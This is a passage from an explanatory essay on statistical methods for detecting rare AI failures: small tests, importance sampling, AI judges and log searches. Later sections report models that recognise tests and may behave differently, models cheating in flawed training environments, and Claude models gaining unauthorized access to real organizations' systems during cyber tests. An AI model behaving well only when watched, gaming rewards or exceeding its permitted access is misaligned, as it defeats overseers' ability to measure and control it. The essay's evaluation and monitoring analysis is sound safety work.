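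The work above predates today's chatbots. More recently, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) compared automatic subgroup discovery with the standard practice of splitting medical data by recorded attributes such as age and sex.

Averages can hide similar differences in language models. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model to be less biased in one respect makes it more biased in others. The researchers found no such effect overall, but when they separated the test questions by context, they found significant deterioration in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. They call this Simpson's paradox, although gains in one context can also cancel losses in another when the share of questions from each context stays the same.

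*The Neighbour's Label* (2026) gives a clear example of cancellation. It tested systems that predict what kind of remark comes next in a dialogue, such as a question or an answer, and measured the effect of letting examples from the same dialogue leak into the training data. With a simple classifier, the leak had opposite effects depending on whether the next remark was the same kind as the last. This happened in all three collections of dialogues, but the overall score fell in two and rose in one. Someone who saw only the overall scores could have mistaken a serious flaw in the test for a slightly weaker system.

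### What splitting costs

The case for averages is that they use all the data. Suppose a developer expects 100 failures a month, spread evenly over 20 categories, or 5 in each. Chance causes much larger percentage swings in each category's count than in the total. Even if the underlying failure rates stay the same, there is a 48% chance that at least one category will have 10 or more failures and seem to have doubled.

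The developer can avoid most of these false alarms by raising the limit for each category, but will then miss more real increases. The table compares an alarm for 118 or more failures in total with an alarm for 13 or more in any one category. It assumes that failures are independent and that the developer knows the usual rates.

| What happens | Chance that the total raises the alarm | Chance that some category raises the alarm |
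|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 4% | 4% |
| All 20 rates rise by 30% | 86% | 28% |
| One rate doubles | 11% | 24% |
| One rate grows fivefold | 58% | Over 99% |

Monitoring the total is much better than monitoring each category separately for detecting a small rise across all categories, but separate monitoring is much better for detecting a large rise in one category. Both are poor at detecting a doubling in a single small category. A developer who can run only one alarm has to decide which kind of growth is more likely or more dangerous, but running both takes little extra work once someone has sorted the failures.

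### Reporting by category

Akhtar and colleagues recommend reporting results by subgroup and publishing confidence intervals. One common format gives the average and the worst category's score. This prevents a strong average from hiding a very weak category, but it can still hide a growing failure rate. In the example with ten categories, the worst score rises from 98% to 99%, because the category that deteriorated started out as the best. The developer would also have to report the largest change in any category to reveal the tenfold increase.

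The worst category's measured failure rate also tends to be higher than its true rate. If 20 categories have the same true failure rate and each is expected to have 5 failures, there is a 76% chance that at least one will have 9 or more. Publishers should therefore report the number of categories and the number of failures in the worst one, so that readers can judge how much of its difference from the average may be due to chance.

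Partial pooling deals with luck more systematically. It pulls each category's estimated failure rate towards the overall rate, most strongly for categories with the least data. In a simple version, the estimate is (*k* + *mr*) / (*n* + *m*), where *k* is the number of failures in *n* runs, *r* is the overall failure rate, and *m* is the number of imaginary runs added at that rate.

If the overall rate is 0.5% and *m* is 1,000, partial pooling reduces the raw rate of a category with 12 failures in 1,000 runs from 1.2% to 0.85%. A category with 120 failures in 10,000 runs has the same raw rate, but its estimate is 1.14% because there is much more evidence that its rate differs from the overall rate. Analysts usually estimate *m* from the data, making it large if the categories' rates vary no more than chance would predict and small if they vary a lot.

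But partial pooling also shrinks real increases. If the 12 failures come from a new and dangerous fault, 0.85% is an underestimate. The method works best for similar categories, and it makes little sense to pull the failure rate for requests about biological weapons towards the rate for spelling mistakes.

Choosing the categories in advance guards against a different error. An analyst who splits the data in enough ways will eventually find an alarming or reassuring subgroup. Waymo says it publishes its benchmarks and planned analyses beforehand, and evaluates an outcome only once it has enough miles to detect a difference. It does not yet report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles to do so. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) likewise takes its eleven crash types from classifications already in common use.

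Fixed categories don't help find failures that nobody foresaw. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the fraction 2/7 caused most of one model's errors, and no tester would have reserved a category for problems containing it. Someone has to keep reading individual failures and looking for patterns, then check each suspected pattern on fresh data, since the failures that suggested it will seem to confirm it. If the pattern appears in the fresh data too, it can become a category with its own measure of exposure. For construction closures, that would be the number of closures the cars encounter, because a rate per mile would include millions of miles without a closure.

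## What a test with few or no failures can show

Suppose a tester runs a chatbot through 20,000 independent conversations and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, each conversation passes with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^20,000. This is 82% at a failure rate of 0.001% and about one in 22,000 at 0.05%. The tester can therefore nearly rule out a rate of 0.05% but has very little evidence against a rate of 0.001%.

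### The rule of three

A tester who sees no failures can set an upper limit on the failure rate by finding the rate at which a test would show none only 5% of the time. That rate is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, where *n* is the number of runs. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

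For 20,000 runs, this gives the 0.015% limit quoted earlier for version 1 of the chatbot, or 15,000 failures a day at 100 million conversations a day. Some software gives a higher limit of 3.7/*n* because it computes a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5% above the upper end. The one-sided limit rises to 4.7/*n* with one failure and 6.3/*n* with two.

Repeated tests without failures are weak evidence that a low failure rate has stayed low. If the true rate rises from 0.0002% to 0.002% between versions, daily failures grow from 200 to 2,000, yet a tester with 20,000 runs per version has a 64% chance of seeing no failures in either version. Lowering the upper limit that a failure-free test puts on the rate takes proportionally more runs, about 300,000 for a limit of 0.001% and three million for 0.0001%.

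### Repeated prompts

The rule of three counts independent runs, so it gives too low a limit when testers run the same prompts repeatedly.

The standard correction divides the number of runs by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. The correlation is 0 if the choice of prompt makes no difference and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does. With 200 prompts run 100 times each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 20,000 runs are equivalent to about 1,835 independent ones, which is the effective sample size. Using this number in the rule of three raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.015% to 0.16%.

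Kaur warns that this last step is a rough approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which failure rates vary from prompt to prompt around an average. For this test, the model gives a limit of about 0.065%, which is well below 0.16% but more than four times the limit for independent runs. With a correlation of 1, the repeats add no information and the limit is 1.5%.

A test with no failures also can't be used to estimate the correlation, because it can't show whether failures cluster. The tester has to use a value from a similar test that did produce failures, or assume a cautious one.

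Published results often omit the information readers need to make the correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 test prompts. If each prompt counts as one trial, the 95% interval for the share of prompts that fail is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users.

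### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur asks how strongly a result favours one failure rate over another, whereas an upper limit describes which rates remain possible. For example, a model's failure rate might be either 0.1% or 0.05%. A test with 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, would produce no failures 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% of the time at the lower one. Dividing 59% by 77% gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77 for a test with no failures. If the two rates seemed equally likely beforehand, multiplying the even odds by 0.77 leaves a 44% probability that the higher rate is correct.

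Evidence can be measured in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. The clean result provides 0.375 bits of evidence. A single failure in the 520 prompts would have a likelihood ratio of 1.54, or 0.625 bits, and raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 61%.

If the higher rate is *p* and the lower one is *rp*, a clean result on *n* prompts has the likelihood ratio [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*(1 − *r*)) for small rates. One failure has almost the same ratio multiplied by 1/*r*, because a failure is 1/*r* times as likely at the higher rate. The two results are equally strong evidence when *np*(1 − *r*) equals half of ln(1/*r*), and a failure is stronger evidence when it is less than that. For 520 prompts and a halved rate, they are equal at *p* = 0.133%. The table gives Kaur's figures on either side of that rate and adds the direction of the evidence.

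| Higher rate (the lower rate is half of it) | Clean result in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.779 bits for the lower rate | 2.772 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 1.882 bits for the lower rate | 0.879 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 0.375 bits for the lower rate | 0.625 bits for the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 0.038 bits for the lower rate | 0.963 bits for the higher rate |
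| 0.001% | 0.004 bits for the lower rate | 0.996 bits for the higher rate |

In the first two rows, even one failure counts in the model's favour, because a 1% failure rate would produce about five. In the last two rows, a test with no failures barely helps distinguish the lower rate from the higher one. If the lower rate belongs to an old version of a model and the higher one to its successor, the failure rate has doubled, and a test of the successor with no failures gives almost no reason to doubt the increase.

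Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" of a test as the most evidence that any single result could supply with a fixed number of runs. The strongest evidence of safety a test can supply is a result with no failures. Rescoring or combining the results afterwards cannot raise the ceiling. With 100,000 independent runs, even a result with no failures cannot halve the odds that a model fails at a given rate rather than at half that rate, if the higher rate is below about 0.0014%. At 100 million conversations a day, a model with a failure rate just under 0.0014% would still fail almost 1,400 times daily.

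The evidence needed depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, should want those odds cut a hundredfold before release. If an unsafe model fails at twice the rate of a safe one, that takes 915 runs without a failure when the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

### An audit of eight test suites

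Kaur also calculated the chance that each of eight published test suites would detect a failure rate halving from 1% to 0.5%. The chance ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a version of SafetyBench with 2,100. For AdvBench, it was 22.6%. An 80% chance would require about 3,679 prompts for each of the two models compared. A doubling from 0.5% to 1% is just as hard to detect, so a developer who relied on any of these suites could easily miss it.

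The second question was how often an unsafe model would get a clean result, meaning no failures. If the model fails on 1% of prompts, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of a clean result below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. If it fails on 0.1%, it would get a clean result 59.4% of the time on AdvBench and 73.1% on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. Keeping the chance below 5% at that failure rate would take almost 3,000 prompts, more than any of the suites contains.

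These figures reflect little beyond the size of the suites, because the failure rates are assumed and the calculation ignores the quality of the prompts. XSTest's 250 prompts measure whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz, so neither directly measures how often a model does harm. Regardless of these details, the suites are large enough to detect common failures but far too small to detect rare ones.

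A better test can provide more evidence without more runs. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of skilled attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails to break a model, that result provides 3.17 bits of evidence, as much as about 4,400 ordinary prompts would at a failure rate of 0.1%. If the team would also succeed against 90% of safe models, the same result provides no evidence. To know which case applies, a developer has to try the attack on models known to be unsafe and on acceptable ones. Kaur finds that laboratories often build the unsafe reference models but almost never report the attack's success rate against them.

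### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

A model that answers a prompt safely once may still give a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models the 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

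Jones and colleagues use this hidden variation to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a single sampled response to it shows the behaviour in question. A test can measure this probability even when it is far too low to show up in one attempt per query. The highest elicitation probability will usually be higher in a larger set of queries, and the method predicts how much higher.

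The researchers first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the highest values in many kinds of data follow a Gumbel distribution. In its upper tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

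An invented example shows what the line implies. To keep the arithmetic simple, it uses two points where the real method uses ten:

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability | Its base-10 logarithm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | −4 | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | −3 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | −2.25 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | −1.69 | Forecast |

The logarithm shrinks by a quarter when the number of queries rises from 100 to 1,000, and the forecast assumes that it will shrink by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase. The tester can then predict that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce harmful output about once in 50 attempts, even if the tester has seen none so far.

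Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the test sizes. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time. A simpler baseline, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries, underestimated it 72% of the time, probably because ordinary queries determine most of the distribution's shape.

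The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The line is fitted to only ten scores, and a different sample of test queries can change its slope. A developer comparing two versions should therefore treat a twofold difference between their forecasts as noise.

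Most of these experiments also measured the probability of one particular sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling answers, although a real harmful answer can take many forms. A smaller experiment sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the researchers correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

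### Importance sampling

Another way to save runs is importance sampling, which means testing more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's prompts contain an awkward fraction, which causes a failure 5% of the time, and the other 99% never cause one. The overall failure rate is 0.05%, so 10,000 ordinary runs would produce about 5 failures, and the estimated rate would typically be off by about 45%.

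If the tester takes half of the runs from prompts with the fraction, there will be about 250 failures. These prompts appear 50 times as often as they should, so the tester counts each failure as one-fiftieth of a failure. The weighted total is again 5 and the estimate is still 0.05%, but the typical error falls to about 6%.

The tester needs to know which problems the model is likely to get wrong. Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find this out for mathematics problems made from templates. The method started by drawing all names and numbers equally often. After each round, it shifted the draws part of the way towards the values that appeared in the problems the model got wrong. After ten rounds, the researchers took between 10% and 50% of the draws from the original distribution and the rest from the new one. This "defensive" mixing keeps any single failure from receiving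 an enormous weight. If 10% of the draws come from the original distribution, the weight can't exceed ten.

The savings ranged from nothing to 156-fold, and most were more than twofold. The largest was for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, and it depended on how the researchers defined a failure. They asked each question several times and counted a failure only if the majority answer was wrong. The saving was 156-fold with 16 answers per question, 2.75-fold with 8, and almost nothing with 4. Majority voting removes occasional errors and leaves those that a model makes almost every time, which are the easiest to find. A user who asks a question once can get the occasional errors too.

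The savings also come from the best settings, which Kim and colleagues identified using a reference failure rate computed from a billion resampled answers. A tester facing a new model wouldn't have such a reference. Ordinary conversations also don't come with a list of variables to adjust or a correct answer to compare against. And the method gains little where failures are spread widely, as they may be in a weaker model.

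Angell and colleagues apply the same principle to a model's answers instead of its prompts. They alter the model's internal activations, a technique called steering, to make it give harmful answers far more often. They then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the unaltered model is to produce it. Their method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The comparison excluded requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it gives little support to the method's much lower estimates. Steering requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack.

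### Samples that miss part of the behaviour

Importance sampling gives poor estimates when the altered model or choice of prompts seldom produces some of the failures that occur in ordinary use. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They generated a billion short responses from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and labelled them for simple behaviours such as swearing or mentioning goblins. From these they built 21 tasks, with known true frequencies ranging from about one in ten to one in 100,000. They then tested methods of making the model show each behaviour more often, and compared the resulting examples with those in the original responses.

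No method produced faithful examples with little compute. Instructing the model to show the behaviour took little compute, but the examples differed greatly from those that occurred naturally. Steering succeeded on 12 of the 21 tasks and failed completely on the rest. It always worked for swearing and never for goblins, regardless of how common the behaviour was. Training the model on real examples gave the most faithful results, but finding those examples took so much ordinary sampling that the method caught up with the low-compute ones only after about a million runs.

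The researchers also used 960 samples from each altered model to estimate how often the behaviour occurred in the original. Estimates from the best two low-compute methods were typically wrong by a factor of 20 to 90. The most compute-intensive training reduced the error to a factor of about four, or slightly over three when the researchers blended the trained model with the original. When an altered model needed more than 960 samples for a reliable estimate, the estimate was usually too low.

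If a new version of a chatbot develops an unfamiliar kind of failure, a sampler tuned to the old kind will seldom produce it, so the estimated failure rate may stay flat while the true rate rises. Defensive mixing helps only if enough ordinary runs remain to include the new failure.

At still lower rates, even a sophisticated method can return an estimate of exactly zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small models. Importance sampling over prompts often found no prompt that triggered the event, and so returned zero. A second method, which recombines the model's internal activations, avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate. The paper's own method breaks the event into a chain of more likely steps. For example, six successive steps with a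 probability of 10% each give a probability of one in a million. This method was more accurate than the second when the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, but it could score worse when underestimates were penalized more. A tester who worries more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm may reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

### Test prompts and real prompts

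The calculations so far apply only to prompts from the same source as the test's. Suppose a chatbot fails only in very long conversations, and in 0.1% of those. Long conversations make up one in 1,000 test runs but one in 20 conversations in real use. The failure rate is then 0.0001% in the test and 0.005% in use, which is 5,000 failures a day. If the failure rate in long conversations rises tenfold, daily failures reach 50,000, but a test of 20,000 runs still has an 82% chance of showing no failures.

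Kaur points out that a test with no failures places no limit on the failure rate in real use unless something links the test prompts to the prompts in real use. More runs don't supply that link. Importance sampling doesn't either, because its weights correct for a distortion that the tester introduced and can calculate, whereas the difference between the test and real use is unknown.

Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is expected, since the benchmarks imitate attackers and most users aren't attacking anything. The benchmark prompts may resemble real attacks quite well, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

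Even small changes in wording can affect how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each StrongREJECT request 25 times without trying to make it better at eliciting harmful answers. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.02% with the original wording to 45% with the most effective rewording. A test that contained only the original request would have made the model look safe on this subject.

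The same researchers accurately predicted the worst cases among unseen requests, but those requests came from the same pool of rewordings as the ones they had tested. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source, and they suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small trial release. This works for ordinary users with steady habits, but less well for attackers who adapt to each new model.

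### Models that recognise a test

Even with perfectly chosen prompts, test results would be misleading if the model behaved differently when tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that each represents test prompts and real ones differently in its internal activations. Given one prompt of each kind, a simple classifier using those activations would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time. An outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

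*EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has detected that actions in a simulation have no consequences. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, artificially raising or lowering models' awareness of being tested had effects that differed in size and direction between models.

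Such a change can hide growth completely. In this invented example, both versions of a chatbot behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test, and never mistake a real conversation for one:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in real use | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| Share of test conversations recognised | 50% | 95% |
| Failure rate in the test | 0.0025% | 0.0025% |
| Expected failures in 20,000 test runs | 0.5 | 0.5 |

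The failure rate in use has grown tenfold and the test results are the same. More runs would only measure 0.0025% more precisely.

Developers can check for this by counting how often a model mentions being tested, both in their tests and in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports similar rates in both, except in tests that try to trick the model into breaking its rules. In those tests, the model sometimes remarks on the attempted trick, which its developers think may be good. However, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cautions that rates of such mentions may be unreliable.

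More realistic tests reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulated use with traditional handwritten tests on three measures of test awareness. All three were within a factor of 2.6 of their real-use levels in the simulations, and much higher in the traditional tests. Reading logs of real conversations avoids the problem of artificial tests, but is possible only after release.

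Some tests may be impossible to disguise as real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute checks the realism of its scenarios against records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. But many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform outside tests. A model with this information could infer that such a task is probably a test, however realistic the details.

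## Sampling deployment logs and counting with imperfect detectors

Once a system is in use, its developer can look for failures in deployment telemetry, the records of how it behaves with real users. These include conversation logs and flags from automatic monitors. The logs are usually far too large for people to read in full, so the developer has to read a sample, run an automatic detector or combine the two.

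Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a month and fails in one of every 100,000, so the month's logs contain about 100 failures. The developer wants to know whether the failure rate doubles the following month.

### Reading a random sample

If staff read a random 1% of the logs, or 100,000 conversations, their sample will contain one failure on average. Even if they recognise every failure, they will find none 37% of the time. If the failure rate doubles the next month, the expected number rises to two, but there is still a 39% chance that the second sample contains no more failures than the first.

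At two minutes per conversation, each of these samples takes about 3,300 hours to read, nearly two years of full-time work for one person. A 10% sample would usually reveal the doubling, since readers would expect to find 10 failures and then 20, but each sample would take ten times as long to read.

### Detectors and false positives

A detector can scan every conversation. It may be a keyword search, a small classifier or a language model told to look for a certain kind of failure. Its sensitivity is the share of true failures it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags.

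In the example, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate flags 90 of the 100 failures and about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless conversations. Fewer than 1% of these roughly 10,090 flags are real failures.

If the failure rate doubles, the detector produces 90 more flags. But the total varies by about 100 from month to month by chance alone, so the increase is easy to miss. About a quarter of the time, the month with twice as many failures will have fewer flags.

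For spotting growth, a low false positive rate can matter more than high sensitivity:

| Sensitivity | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Extra flags if failures double | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 90 | 100 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 90 | 33 |
| 60% | 0.001% | 60 | 100 | 60 | 13 |

The last detector misses 40% of failures, but it is the only one of the three whose monthly total would make a doubling in failures obvious. A developer who wants to help every affected user would still prefer one of the others.

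In two-stage screening, people read only the 10,090 conversations that the first detector flags out of 10 million. If they judge every flag correctly, they confirm 90 failures in the first month and 180 in the second, an increase far too large to attribute to chance. They spend about 340 hours a month reading, a tenth of the time needed for the 1% sample, and find 90 times as many failures.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

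Developers often skip the second stage and publish the share of cases that an AI judge flags. If they know how often the judge makes mistakes, they can correct this figure with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests.

Let θ be the true failure rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate. The judge flags a share *s* of the failures and a share *f* of everything else, so the share of all cases that it flags is

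*p* = *s*θ + *f*(1 − θ) = *f* + (*s* − *f*)θ.

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula for AI judges in the same way. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes the judge is better than random guessing, meaning *s* is greater than *f*.

The correction works well when failures are common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) simulates a judge that flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. When a model's true failure rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the share of answers this judge flags rises only from 13% to 16%, an increase of less than a quarter. The formula recovers both true rates: (13% − 10%) / (70% − 10%) is 5%, and (16% − 10%) / (70% − 10%) is 10%. In the simulations, confidence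 intervals around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true value, while intervals based on the correction contained it about 95% of the time.

At one failure in 100,000, the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The detector in the example flags 0.1009% of all conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones. Dividing the difference, 0.0009%, by 0.899 gives the correct failure rate of 0.001%. But if chance reduces the flags by 1%, the difference disappears. In about 19% of months, the detector would flag fewer than 10,000 conversations, and the formula would give a negative failure rate.

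Analysts commonly replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when using an AI judge to find pairs of similar comments from different reviewers of scientific papers. The judge wrongly matched 3 of 94 pairs that people had labelled as different (3.2%), so the study's estimate was zero whenever the judge matched less than 3.2% of a larger set. A developer who applies the same rule to a rare failure will sometimes publish a zero that means only that there were too few flags to estimate the rate.

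That calculation for the chatbot also assumes that the developer knows the false positive rate exactly. In practice, people have to label a calibration set, a group of cases on which the developer can check the detector's answers. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + θ² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *f*)²,

where *n* is the number of cases the detector scans, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of harmless cases and failures in the calibration set. When θ is tiny, the last term almost vanishes and the middle one dominates, so errors in the false positive rate matter far more than errors in the sensitivity.

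Suppose people label 100,000 harmless conversations and the detector flags about 100 of them. Chance makes that count uncertain by about 10, so the false positive rate could easily be 0.09% or 0.11%. The corrected failure rate is then uncertain by about 11 per 100,000 conversations, when the true rate is 1 per 100,000. Reducing that uncertainty to 1 per 100,000 would take about 12 million labelled harmless conversations, more than the month's logs contain.

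With so many labels, the developer could count the failures directly. Lee and colleagues work out when it is better to use a limited supply of human labels to calibrate a judge than to label a random sample. If a judge errs on 1% of failures and 1% of harmless cases, calibrating it gives the more precise estimate only when the failure rate is above about 1% (and below 99%). For the detector in the example, the failure rate would have to be above roughly 0.14%, which is 140 times the true rate. They also tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two answers is better. None was accurate enough for calibration to beat direct human labelling, although a judge was on an easier benchmark.

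Other corrections start from the failure rate in the human-labelled set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes PPI++, which adjusts this rate using the difference between the shares the judge flags in the labelled and unlabelled sets. This can reduce the variance, but a human-labelled set of 10,000 random conversations has a 10% chance of containing any of the chatbot's failures. Lee and colleagues also show that methods of this kind become biased when failures are more common in one set than in the other. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this bias, so a developer can fill the human-labelled calibration set with known failures.

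The correction requires the judge to make errors at the same rates in the calibration set and the set being measured. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that a developer who reuses one calibration for several models assumes this for every model. If a new model's failures are harder for the judge to recognise, the old correction will understate how often they occur.

### Changes in reviewers and detectors

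A trend based on flags can change or stay flat for reasons unrelated to the failure rate. If staff have time to check only 1,000 randomly chosen flags a month, they will confirm about 9 failures in the example. Suppose traffic then doubles while the failure rate stays the same. There are now 200 failures and 20,180 flags, but staff still confirm about 9. If instead an update to the detector doubles its false positives, the number of confirmed failures falls to between 4 and 5. To estimate the number of true flags, the developer has to multiply the share of real failures among the checked flags by the total number of flags.

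Reviewers also dismiss real failures. If they start to dismiss more of them, the confirmed count can stay flat while the failure rate rises.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such problems in the company's checks on its training environments, the tasks in which models practise and earn rewards. Automated monitors flagged environments that were broken or that models could cheat in, and people reviewed the flags. By spring 2026, faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. This should catch more flaws, but the number of confirmed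 flaws may then rise even if the environments have not become worse.

A change in the detector can have an even larger effect. If an update raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.11%, the detector produces 1,000 more false flags. If the Rogan–Gladen correction still uses the old false positive rate, the result would be an apparent twelvefold rise in failures. A drop in sensitivity can hide a real rise. A developer can distinguish these effects from real growth by running the old and new detectors on the same logs for a while, and by rerunning the new one on older logs.

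The software that acts on a detector's findings also affects what gets counted. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An AI judge scored computer-generated test conversations with the agent, and a separate quality gate decided whether each one passed. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers found 23 distinct defects, such as orders the agent placed without clear confirmation.

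In a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate passed all 220. The gate didn't use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate had recorded 121 failures, all because the agent didn't respond. A chart of the gate's results would therefore show the failure rate falling from 32% to zero, but it wouldn't show mistakes in the orders.

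Such a figure can't be corrected, because a gate that never reacts to a defect has a sensitivity and a false positive rate of zero, which makes the Rogan–Gladen formula 0/0. Zhang and colleagues conclude that automated judges can help catch known faults that return, but can't replace human review. Their evidence comes from a single product, and with 23 defects the true sensitivity could be as high as about 14%, but the missing connection between judge and gate doesn't depend on sample size.

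### Anthropic's searches of its records

In 2026 Anthropic searched its records three times for incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Until that summer, the company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after tests finished.

Anthropic hasn't published the size of that sample. It eventually found incidents in seven test runs. If its reviews had covered a random 10% of runs and caught every incident in those runs, there would still have been a 48% chance of missing all seven. With a 1% sample, the chance would have been 93%.

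Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The first search began on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Within a day, Anthropic had found three incidents involving six runs, the earliest from April. When it published the results on July 30, it had made contact with two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

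In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic disclosed that this search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. The company had relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. They scanned the missed transcripts and found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had happened in January, before the other three.

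SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes the missing transcripts as a separate batch. If the first search never examined that batch, a more accurate detector would not have helped. The number of known incidents rose from three to four because Anthropic searched more records, and the newly discovered incident was the oldest. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the batch, so readers can't calculate an incident rate that covers all four.

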